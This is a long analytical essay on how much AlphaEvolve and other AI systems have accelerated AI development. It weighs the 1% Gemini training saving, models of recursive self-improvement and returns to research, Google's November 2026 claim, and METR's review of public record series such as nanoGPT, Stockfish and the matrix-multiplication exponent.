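The 1% saving may not count as algorithmic efficiency. Gundlach points out in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that much of the research on algorithmic efficiency counts arithmetic operations, but training can also get faster without using fewer operations. AlphaEvolve's rule for the kernel did this by changing how the chip divides up a matrix multiplication, without changing the mathematical operation. To the people paying for the run, this is like having slightly better chips. Tadepalli, drawing on *The Price of Progress*, estimates that hardware performance per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Against that slower trend, a 1% saving is worth about two weeks of hardware progress.

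Advocates of AlphaEvolve could choose an even more favourable comparison, using only the many smaller refinements whose benefit does not depend on scale. By Tadepalli's calculation, these added only about 9% a year, so a 1% saving is worth about six weeks of such progress. This is a fair comparison for a kernel, which is also a small refinement, but it leaves out the source of most progress. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), 72% of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, came from the move to the transformer architecture. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes bring larger gains in larger training runs. Because the large gains came from a few rare changes, 109 kernel improvements are an unrealistic picture of a year's work.

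Counting everything that improves models gives a smaller speedup. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the computing used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Combined with threefold growth in efficiency, this increases what a training run can achieve 15-fold a year, so a 1% saving is worth about 1.4 days of that growth. None of these comparisons supports a claim that the kernel brought advanced AI months closer.

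### Recovered capacity and money saved

AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of all Google's computing resources, not just the part used for AI development. If AI development received a proportional share of what was recovered, researchers would have 0.7% more computing, equal to about 2.3 days of growth if their computing triples each year. The real benefit to AI development is probably smaller, because the rule balances ordinary processor time and memory, while Gemini trains on accelerators. Google has not said how much accelerator capacity the rule recovers, if any.

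Google has not put a value on its savings either, beyond calling them considerable. For a sense of scale, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. If a company spent that much and a quarter of it went to final training runs, cutting the cost of those runs by 1% would save about $100 million a year. The quarter is an assumption, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March 2026 finding that final training runs account for only a minority of spending on computing for research and development. Most of the rest goes to experiments and other development work, and Novikov and colleagues do not say whether their 1% covers those too.

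A saving of $100 million would easily justify the engineering effort, but it is only 0.25% of the assumed bill. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, and at that rate the bill would rise by 0.25% in about 16 hours. The same result can therefore be very valuable to a company and still have little effect on the pace of AI development.

### Expert time

The claim that AlphaEvolve accelerates "research velocity" depends more on the time it saved people than on the 1% reduction in Gemini's training time. Google says AlphaEvolve cut the work on the kernel from weeks to days, and Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports a similar reduction, from weeks to hours.

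Amdahl's law applies here too, with *f* as the share of all research labour that goes into the task. Suppose that tuning a kernel used to take 30 working days and now takes three, and that such work makes up 5% of a laboratory's research labour. The laboratory's labour then goes

$$\frac{1}{0.95 + 0.05/10} \approx 1.047$$

times as far. If kernel tuning took no time at all, the factor would be only 1.053. With a share of 1% the factor is 1.009, and with 20% it is 1.22. Google has not published the share. Kernel tuning is specialist work, so 5% of all research labour is probably generous.

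If progress rose in proportion to labour, a factor of 1.047 would add about 17 days of progress each year. That is more than the one-off gain of 3.3 days from the kernel itself, so the time saved for engineers could be the more important effect, although it is less well documented. The real effect would probably be smaller than 17 days, because researchers also need computing for experiments and some of the additional work would duplicate what others are doing. The three days in the example also leave out the time people spend writing the evaluator and checking the result, since they count only machine time.

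More recent claims about labour concern general coding agents and are much larger. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. By Amdahl's law, a fourfold increase is possible only if at least three-quarters of the work has become faster. Anthropic thinks the true increase was somewhat lower. It also reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Human review of this code has become a new bottleneck.

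### Why one test shows 52-fold and Gemini gained 1%

Clark also cites Anthropic's test of speeding up a small model's training code, in which Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. This seems to contradict AlphaEvolve's 1% figure, because both numbers describe a change in how long it takes to train a model.

The main reason for the difference is probably how much waste the original code contained. A 52-fold speed-up means about 98% of the original running time was avoidable. No laboratory would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run with code that wasteful. At Google, experts had already designed the rule that AlphaEvolve replaced, so there was much less to gain. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on the starting code and should not be read as a speed-up of real training.

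Claude also had more freedom than AlphaEvolve, since it could work on the training code as a whole, while AlphaEvolve changed how one kernel divides up its work. That kernel took about 5.3% of Gemini's training time, so no improvement to it could have made training more than about 1.06 times as fast.

Mythos Preview may also be much better than the Gemini models behind AlphaEvolve in 2025, but this can explain only part of the gap. In May 2025, when DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about threefold on Anthropic's test, which is still far more than 1%.

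The test is more useful for comparing models with one another than with people. The rise from a threefold to a 52-fold speedup on the same task is strong evidence that models have become better at optimising code. Anthropic says that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup, but not what the researcher could reach in a month. The longer period matters because production code has often had months of skilled work.

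Other results fit this explanation. Novikov and colleagues reported in May 2026 that the software company Schrödinger had used AlphaEvolve to train and run its models of atomic forces about four times as fast. Klarna also doubled its training speed with AlphaEvolve. Both companies had probably put less effort into their training code than Google had into Gemini's, but this is a guess because the companies' reports don't describe the starting code.

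### Later gains at Google, Meta and OpenAI

Other efficiency gains that companies have reported since May 2025 are difficult to compare because each applies to something different.

| Company | Reported gain | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Google, with AlphaEvolve | 20% less | Extra data written to storage by Spanner, a database |
| Google, with AlphaEvolve | nearly 9% less | Storage space that software takes up |
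| Google, with AlphaEvolve | two days instead of months | Finding better rules for what to keep in a cache, a small, fast memory |
| Meta, with KernelEvolve | 1.5 to 2 times as fast | Kernels for production workloads |
| OpenAI, with GPT-5.6 Sol | more than 15% | Efficiency of generating tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces |

OpenAI's result is the closest to AI improving itself. A language model normally produces one token at a time, which is slow. A small draft model can speed this up by proposing several tokens, which the main model then checks all at once. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol improved its own draft model by planning and running hundreds of tests of different sizes, structures and features. It also supervised the draft model's training and intervened when hardware failed.

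If 15% greater efficiency means 1.15 times as many tokens from the same computing, each token needs 13% less computing. At threefold growth in efficiency, this would be worth about 46 days, far more than the saving from AlphaEvolve's kernel, but only if running the model consisted entirely of generating tokens. The model also has to process its input. The gain reduces the computing needed to run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not necessarily the computing needed to train its successor. It could still help research, because AI agents that run experiments generate many tokens. If token generation accounted for 30% of a laboratory's research computing, the 15% gain would let the laboratory do about 1.04 times as much work with the same computing.

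Like Google's 23% figure, the speed-ups of Meta's kernels are little help in estimating the speed-up of the whole system without each kernel's share of the total running time. A kernel that runs twice as fast saves 2.5% of the total if it originally took 5% of the time, and 20% if it took 40%.

### What companies have not disclosed

The 1% from May 2025 is still the only published measurement of AlphaEvolve's effect on the training of Gemini. A year later, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as a core part of Google's infrastructure but gave no new number for training. Google has also not published the following:

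- how much of Gemini's training time the kernel took, and which training runs the 1% covers
- how much computing the search used, which one should subtract from the saving
- how much time people spent on preparing the task and on attempts that failed
- how soon engineers would have found a similar improvement themselves.

The speed-up could be considerably smaller if engineers would have found the same improvement anyway. For example, if they would have found it three months later, Google gained the 1% only for those three months. Davis wrote in June 2025 that there was not enough information to evaluate the efficiency gains in depth.

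The undisclosed gains could also be large. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* says it is quite plausible that AI laboratories are finding efficiency improvements at a growing rate and keeping them secret, although public optimisation records show no clear acceleration. The 3.3-day estimate covers only one published improvement, not everything AI has contributed at Google. The total could be much larger, but showing that would require evidence other than the 1%.

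### Common errors

- Quoting 23% as the gain in training. A training run 1.23 times as fast would be worth about 69 days at threefold growth, roughly 20 times the correct value.
- Adding percentages of different wholes. The 0.7% of Google's computing, the 1% of Gemini's training time and the 32% for FlashAttention do not add up to 33.7% of anything. If training Gemini took a quarter of Google's computing, the first two together would be worth about 0.95% of the total.
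- Counting the FlashAttention gain towards training. AlphaEvolve optimised that code for a model already in use.
- Converting the 52-fold test result into time. The formula gives 3.6 years of progress at threefold growth, but real training code does not contain that much waste.
- Treating a repeated number as a new result. Google Cloud still advertises AlphaEvolve with the 23%, 1% and 0.7% from 2025, so a recent page with these numbers is not evidence of further gains.

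## Judging whether such gains feed on themselves

A gain worth 3.3 days of progress would matter much more if it helped to produce the next gain. Suppose each day that AlphaEvolve saves leads to *k* more days saved in the next round of development. The total saving is then

$$3.3\,(1 + k + k^2 + \dots) = \frac{3.3}{1-k} \text{ days, if } k < 1$$

If *k* is zero, the total stays at 3.3 days. If *k* is 0.5, the total is 6.6 days. If *k* is 1, every round adds another 3.3 days, and above 1, each round adds more than the one before. Any value above zero literally counts as recursive self-improvement, but the gains shrink toward zero unless *k* is at least 1.

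Repeated gains feed on themselves only if earlier ones help produce later ones. If Google's engineers cut training time by 1% every year for ten years, they would save 9.6% in all, but the tenth cut might not depend on the first. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey that is not yet peer-reviewed, makes the same distinction. It finds that AI systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but it finds no proof of self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

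People often disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun because they mean different things by it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that some people apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, while others reserve it for full automation. They prefer to ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or chips. The loosest definition covers AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini's training, but it also covers compilers.

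### A model of the feedback loop

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, models what might happen once AI does all AI research, assuming the number of chips stays fixed. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI research, which improves the software further. But good ideas get harder to find, and researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work.

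Whether such gains feed on themselves depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling the effort makes the software about 2.3 times as efficient if *r* is 1.2, and about 1.7 times as efficient if *r* is 0.8.

Each new doubling of efficiency therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the last. Meanwhile the AI workforce has doubled, so in the simplest version of the model the time needed changes by a factor of

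$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

The table shows ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, assuming the first takes three months. Forethought assumes this doubling time for recent software progress.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 14 months | 6.2 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 3 months | 2.5 years |
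| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.1 months | 1.6 years |

Forethought's full formula multiplies the exponent by a number *p*, which reflects how much researchers get in one another's way. If *p* is 0.5, the factors 0.89 and 1.19 become 0.94 and 1.09. Progress then speeds up or slows down more gradually, but the dividing line between the two is still *r* = 1.

Forethought estimates that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and a probability of about 60% that it is above 1. Across that range, each doubling could take from 0.61 to 2.8 times as long as the last. The researchers say they don't have much faith in the specific numbers.

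Progress can't accelerate forever, so the model has a ceiling, which Forethought guesses is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (20 to 53 doublings) above the starting point. The model lowers *r* by a fixed amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling. Starting from 1.2, *r* falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings, so progress accelerates for only three to nine doublings and then slows. If the ceiling is 10 orders of magnitude above the starting point and *p* is 1, the fastest doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the first.

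At these middle values, most of the speed comes from the initial jump when AI takes over research, not from the feedback. Forethought assumes that AI then supplies 900 times as much research labour and software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Overall, it forecasts a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would.

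AlphaEvolve does not fit this model because people still choose its problems and usually write its evaluators. Doubling Gemini's efficiency would therefore not double the research labour at Google.

### Why one gain cannot reveal the returns to research

Estimating *r* requires knowing how much efficiency rose and how much research effort that took. Google has published a 1% reduction in Gemini's training time but not the effort behind it, and the reduction alone doesn't determine *r*. If AlphaEvolve's search added 0.5% to all previous research on training efficiency, *r* would be about 2; if it added 1%, about 1; and if it added 2%, about 0.5.

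The total effort is also hard to define. Google's engineers build on work by universities and other companies, and nobody knows how much of that to count. Leaving out failed searches would make the effort look too small and *r* too large.

Even a reliable figure for one kernel might not apply to the next improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel running at 50% of its possible efficiency, which can at most double in speed. We would need data on a series of gains in the same kind of work, and the effort behind each, to see whether returns are falling.

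One can instead estimate returns from long-run growth. If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, the return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, which gives a return of exactly 1. Their measure of effort includes the computing used for experiments as well as labour, so this return is not quite Forethought's *r*.

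The distinction matters if labour grows and computing doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing models. If that share also measures how strongly research effort responds to labour, doubling labour alone raises effort by only 26%. A return of 1 on total effort then becomes a return of one-third on labour, far below the dividing line. Smarter AI researchers could offset some of this reduction. Forethought's range already adjusts for both effects, which is one reason it is so wide.

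### AlphaEvolve's own loop

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so the question is whether making Gemini's training more efficient also made AlphaEvolve better. In their 2025 white paper, Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as "moderate" and the feedback loops as "on the order of months". If a cycle takes six months, for example, there was time for three between May 2025 and November 2026, and three gains of 1% would add up to about 3%.

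There is some evidence that a better Gemini makes a better AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues searched for matrix multiplication methods with a version that used only a small language model. It did worse on average over three runs than the full system did with the same amount of computing.

The weakest step in the feedback loop is from more efficient training to a better Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that a 2.7-fold increase in training compute, or an equivalent improvement in efficiency, adds about 6.5 points. If Google put the whole 1% saving into a larger training run, Gemini would gain about 0.07 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, and a gain one-fifteenth that size would be very hard to detect in AlphaEvolve's results.

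Nobody has published a test of the whole loop, in which AlphaEvolve improves Gemini and a better Gemini improves AlphaEvolve. Google could test the second half by running AlphaEvolve on the same problems with successive versions of Gemini. To test the first half, it would have to work out how much of Gemini's improvement came from AlphaEvolve, since Gemini improves for many other reasons too.

There are other ways for AlphaEvolve's gains to feed back:

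- **Distillation.** Google could train the next Gemini on what AlphaEvolve's searches find, so that the model can produce directly what once took thousands of attempts. Novikov and colleagues called this a natural next step in 2025 and thought it would probably improve the next AlphaEvolve. They have not reported doing it.
- **Data and model design.** In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues listed synthetic data and the building blocks of neural networks among AlphaEvolve's uses. Unlike a faster kernel, these could change what a model learns, but the report gives no results for either.
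- **Prompts.** AlphaEvolve also evolves the instructions in its own prompts. Without this feature, it did worse on matrix multiplication. This is a real case of a system improving how it makes improvements, but the team does not report that the benefit grows from one run to the next.
- **Chips.** Google also uses AlphaEvolve in chip design, but designing a specialised chip often takes years, so this loop is much slower than the one through software.
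- **Money.** A company can spend what it saves on more chips. Forethought's model leaves this out by holding computing fixed, but Cunningham and colleagues consider such loops within AI companies to be obviously under way.

### The cost of testing candidates

Large searches are practical when each candidate takes little compute to test. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a single AlphaEvolve job generated and tested about 2,500 designs for probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. To test candidates for Gemini's kernel, AlphaEvolve only had to time each one on real chips.

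An idea for training a better language model can be far more expensive to test. If each test costs 1% as much as training one of the most capable models, testing 1,000 candidates costs as much as training ten such models.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and experiments used the other 90%. If those final runs amounted to one frontier run, the experiments used as much computing as nine frontier runs. That is enough computing for only 900 tests that each use 1% of a frontier run. To test 2,500 candidates with a tenth of the computing used for experiments, OpenAI would have to keep each test below 0.04% of a frontier run.

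Tests also take time. If a frontier run takes 100 days, a test that uses 1% as much computing takes a day on the same chips. Testing candidates in parallel doesn't reduce the total computing, and an evolutionary search can't test them all at once, because later candidates build on earlier results.

More AI labour does not remove this limit by itself. A laboratory with a million AI researchers could still have to wait for computing power to test their good ideas. But better researchers might choose more promising experiments and so need fewer tests for each discovery.

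### Whether small experiments can stand in for large ones

Researchers already save much of this compute by trying ideas on small models. If a test uses 0.01% of a frontier run's compute instead of 1%, testing 1,000 candidates uses a tenth of a run's compute. A laboratory could then search for promising ideas on small models and test only the best at full size.

Forethought cites a survey by the AI 2027 team that supports this reply. The AI researchers surveyed thought that a tenfold cut in computing would slow their progress by about 40%. With some further assumptions, their estimate implies that fully automated research would make software progress 21 times as fast.

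That conclusion extrapolates far beyond the survey. If AI supplies 900 times as much labour and the number of chips stays fixed, each unit of labour has 1/900 as much computing, rather than the tenth considered in the survey. If research keeps 60% of its pace after each tenfold cut, it keeps 22% after a 900-fold cut. But researchers who can manage with a tenth of their computing may find their experiments become useless long before it falls to 1/900.

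There is also evidence that tests on small models can fail to reveal some of the most important improvements. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that progress in pretraining, the main stage of a model's training, reduces the computing needed by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at frontier scale. A search that tests ideas only on small models could discard an idea that would work well on a large one.

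In an appendix, they illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Here *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more computing power. If capability worked this way, even a perfect automated researcher with a fixed number of chips would soon run out of useful improvements.

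Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more optimistic explanation for the same evidence. Laboratories have had more computing power every year, so researchers have had good reason to look for ideas that pay off at larger scale. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for other ideas and find them. We can't tell from the historical record, because laboratories have never had to do research for long without getting more chips.

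Evidence from automated research is mixed on whether methods found in small experiments work on larger models. Anthropic had Claude-based agents study how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, but their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. In a later study by Chen and colleagues, the agents' methods did work on models up to 4.7 times as large. That is encouraging, but the increase in scale from a cheap experiment to a frontier training run is much larger.

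Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure directly how well labour can replace computing by comparing how AI companies used the two as their relative prices changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, say the findings do not settle the question. They propose an experiment in which a laboratory gives teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compares their progress. This would be expensive, so they suggest using AI labour instead of human labour. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both.

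### Whether faster engineering is enough

AlphaEvolve's contributions to AI development are mostly engineering, and people largely agree about what faster engineering can do alone. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a newsletter article critical of the AI 2027 scenario, argues that AI systems are becoming good at rapid trial and error to improve narrow scores. It argues that such work makes models a bit better, but isn't how someone decides to train GPT-3 or builds the first reasoning model.

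The article gives an example from Tülu 3, a project on training language models after pretraining. A small set of synthetic data about following instructions unexpectedly improved mathematics and reasoning too. The writer calls this a lucky find that a search guided by a score could not have worked towards. The example is less decisive than it sounds, since an evaluator that also measured mathematics would have detected the improvement, though somebody would have had to include mathematics in the test.

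A commenter who thinks a rapid software explosion is likely replied that AI 2027 forecasts only about a fivefold speed-up of AI research from fully automated engineering, and the commenter expected about threefold. The larger speed-ups in the scenario come from AI that is better than people at all of AI research, including the messy work with data. AI 2027 estimates that people would need about five years to get from automated engineers to automated researchers without AI's help.

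The dispute is therefore about how long that step takes and how much automated engineering shortens it, and AlphaEvolve's kernels provide little evidence about either.

Anthropic goes further and argues that acceleration would compound even if Claude never learned to choose research directions well. On this view, people would spend their time setting directions, a small share of the work, and each would steer far more research. This could make a laboratory much faster, but if choosing directions was originally 5% of the work and people still do all of it, Amdahl's law limits the gain in labour to 20-fold. That gain would be a one-off unless people found ways to choose directions faster or AI took over part of that 5%.

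### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues combine the available data into a rough estimate. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if

$$\text{return to research} \times e \times 6.5 > 1$$

where *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and 6.5 is the number of points that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds. With a return to research of 1, *e* must be above about 15%. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

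They estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold increase in output, which works out to 9% per point over those 16 points. The left side of the condition is then about 0.6, which means that a gain in efficiency leads to a further gain a little over half as large.

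The true figure could easily be lower. Anthropic thinks fourfold is too high, and a twofold increase would be only 4.4% a point. The staff were also estimating their own output, while research depends on computing for experiments too.

But the conclusion that the loop is still too weak depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The table applies the same formula to other estimates of that rate, again with research effort tripling each year.

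| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.63 | 9.4% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7.3% |

The 9% estimate is almost enough at sixfold growth and more than enough at tenfold growth. If the tenfold estimate and the staff's fourfold figure are both right, the condition has already been met. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the loop was more likely too weak than strong enough, but any shortfall is smaller than comparing 9% with 15% suggests.

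An average over 16 points also hides changes along the way. If the whole fourfold increase had come from the last eight points, the recent gain would be 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is rising, and cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used by coding models grew 100-fold in six months. This shows that OpenAI relies on AI much more than before, but it doesn't measure how much faster its research became.

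Even if the loop became strong enough, the acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of training that are easy to score until the other parts limit further progress. Kernels are a likely place for such a spurt because they are easy to test and can only be improved so much.

To improve the estimate, Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Another kernel result would not provide any of this information.

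### Google's claim of November 2026

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, made the most direct claim that the loop is already working. In a Financial Times interview published on 30 November, he credited advances in recursive self-improvement with speeding up Google's model development and improving its models (Mint, 2026). Google had recently released four Gemini models, named Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. He also said Google would keep human oversight of the process because of concerns about losing control (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*).

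Neither account of the interview gives a figure for the effect. According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, he did not explain how Google applies self-improvement or attribute all the progress to it. He said much of the improvement came from investments and decisions made six or seven months earlier, and that there had been no sudden big change. Google also designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, and its co-founder Sergey Brin now works with the Gemini researchers every day. Any of these could have contributed to the new models.

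Kavukcuoglu can see internal data that outsiders can't, so his statement is good evidence that Google now uses AI widely to develop Gemini. It is much weaker evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. He was explaining how his company had caught up with its rivals, which gave him a reason to emphasise an impressive cause, and he may have been using the term in its loosest sense.

Xataka presents AlphaEvolve as a precedent for the claim that such gains feed on themselves, citing the 23% kernel speed-up, which cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. This result shows that AlphaEvolve helped somewhat with building Gemini, but not that its help made the next Gemini better at such work. Google could support the stronger claim by publishing successive gains from the same kind of work, along with the effort and computing power each required.

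## Checking the public record for faster discovery

Outsiders can't see Google's internal gains, but they can check records that anyone can try to break. For years people have competed to train a small language model faster, write a stronger chess engine or multiply matrices with fewer operations. If evolutionary program search had greatly sped up this kind of work, these records should have started to improve faster.

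### How to test a series of records

A fair test needs a series that began well before the AI systems did, so that there is a normal pace to compare with. The tester should also fix a break date before looking at the data, because almost any uneven series seems to speed up somewhere. For a measure such as running time, where improvements multiply, the acceleration is the slope after the break divided by the slope before it:

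$$A = \frac{\ln(y_2/y_1)\,/\,(t_2-t_1)}{\ln(y_1/y_0)\,/\,(t_1-t_0)}$$

Here $y_0$, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the efficiencies at the start of the series, at the break date and at the end, and $t_0$, $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the corresponding dates. If *A* is 1, the rate of progress has not changed, and if *A* is 2, it has doubled.

A bend in the line could have causes other than AI, such as more people joining the competition or a change in the rules for counting. AI could have had an effect even if the line is straight, because improvements usually get harder to find and the series might otherwise have slowed down.

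### What METR found in August 2026

On 14 August 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a comparison of 22 such series in its *Notes*. It was written by Nate Rush and Tom Cunningham, who also worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. AI agents collected all the data and did the analysis. Rush and Cunningham audited the results, but they warn that mistakes probably remain and call their readings "very loose observations". They used January 2026 as the candidate break date, but May 2025 would be better for testing AlphaEvolve.

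Software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit, showed the sharpest change. The fourth column below shows the 2026 count scaled up to a full year.

| Software | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate against 2025 | Marked as AI finds in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a file-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18 |
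| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

The largest proportional increases start from very small numbers, and only 1.3% of Microsoft's 2026 vulnerabilities show any sign of AI involvement. Serious flaws have also increased less than minor ones. The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have exploited. That gap may partly reflect timing, since exploitation can come months or years later. Even so, a rise this steep in several independent counts is hard to explain without AI. The rise is not evidence for evolutionary program search, though. Anthropic says it gave Claude Mythos Preview little more than a request to find a vulnerability in a program.

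In mathematics, METR found a likely but weaker acceleration. Combinatorics submissions to arXiv, where mathematicians post papers before publication, rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but more papers may not mean more discoveries. Solutions to Erdős problems also seem to be coming faster, but their dates are unreliable, and the rate had already risen in 2024 for reasons nobody has explained.

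Lists of problems that mathematicians drew up in advance are a cleaner test, but they are short. Ben Green's list of 100 open problems had 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025, a little under two a year. Mathematicians and AI systems then resolved two more, and half of a third, between January and mid-August 2026. If the half is counted as a whole and solutions arrive at random at the old rate, the chance of three or more in that time is about 11%. The count therefore fits an acceleration but doesn't establish one. The pace has if anything slowed on the Open Problems Project, a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, and none of the solutions there is credited to AI.

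### Seven series of optimisation records

AlphaEvolve should have made the most difference in optimisation, because every series there has a score. METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven.

| Series | What improves | Pace | AI contributions by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | Time to train a small language model to a set quality | 45 minutes in May 2024, 1.43 in March 2026 | Five records |
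| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip | Latest accepted record cut 2.59 seconds by about 23% | That latest record |
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial optimisation program | 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in the releases of 2022 to 2025 | None announced |
| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to a public set of optimisation problems | Largest waves in 2019 and 2020 | None stated |
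| Stockfish | Strength of a chess engine on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | One small speed patch |
| Hutter Prize | Compression of a fixed sample of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 | None claimed |
| Matrix-multiplication exponent | Growth in the work needed for large matrices | 2.3737 in 2010, 2.371339 in 2024 | None |

Gurobi's series can't show whether anything changed after January 2026, because Gurobi publishes one release a year and the four in the table all came out before then. Stockfish is the best test of the seven series, because a third party plays every development version 20,000 times against the same old version on the same machine, which measures its strength to within a few points. At its usual pace the engine would gain about 31 points between January and mid-August, so a doubling of that pace would have been easy to see. But nobody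 has reported a large AI effort on Stockfish, so its steady pace may only show that few people have tried to improve it with AI.

In April, METR (2026) classified the 77 nanoGPT records that 36 contributors had set by then. Four listed an AI agent alongside a human contributor, and all four agents were specialised research systems. One of them, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. METR rated the ideas behind all four records as shallow or moderate, which is no worse than a random sample of recent human records. Four cases are also too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. Nobody has disclosed how many failed attempts or how much human direction the four records took.

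The nanoGPT series also shows how much the answer depends on the baseline. The record barely moved between January and August 2025, then fell by a fifth within three months, according to the post *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. That was a dramatic acceleration compared with the months just before. METR cites an estimate that training became about 700 times as fast between 2019 and 2026, and against that long-run average *A* is about 0.95, or no change. Against the average for the competition itself, which made training 31 times as fast in 22 months, *A* is only about 0.5. This last comparison is the least fair, because much of the early progress was copying known techniques. Cunningham and Rush think unacknowledged use of AI could have contributed to the progress since September 2025.

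The AI company Hiverge used its own system to set the latest accepted record on CIFAR-10. Someone has since claimed a time of 1.828 seconds using Claude Fable 5, but the organisers haven't accepted it, and there are doubts about whether the program keeps to the spirit of the task. METR does not consider the two gains unusually large for this competition.

### The matrix-multiplication exponent since August

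Multiplying two large *n*×*n* matrices takes about $n^\omega$ operations, where ω is the matrix-multiplication exponent. Quanta Magazine (2024) explains that ω can't be lower than 2 because writing down the answer takes about $n^2$ steps. The best proven upper bound fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990 and has moved very little since. In mid-August, METR could still say that humans had proved every improvement.

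AlphaEvolve contributed to the next one, which came out the same month. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. The best method at the time turns the search for a bound into a very large optimisation problem, in which any valid choice of parameters proves some bound. The team reformulated the problem to handle nearly 7 million parameters instead of about 25,000, and wrote a new program to optimise them. These changes alone produced about 60% of the improvement. The team then let AlphaEvolve rewrite the program, running each version for about five hours on one graphics processor, which produced the rest.

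Seven earlier improvements had lowered the bound since 1990, and five of them were larger than this one. AlphaEvolve helped continue the series at roughly its usual pace. Dupont and colleagues expect that a much larger improvement would need new mathematical ideas. In October, Zadeh used the same framework to reach a bound of 2.37115924 in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026). Generative AI helped with the numerical work, the software and the manuscript.

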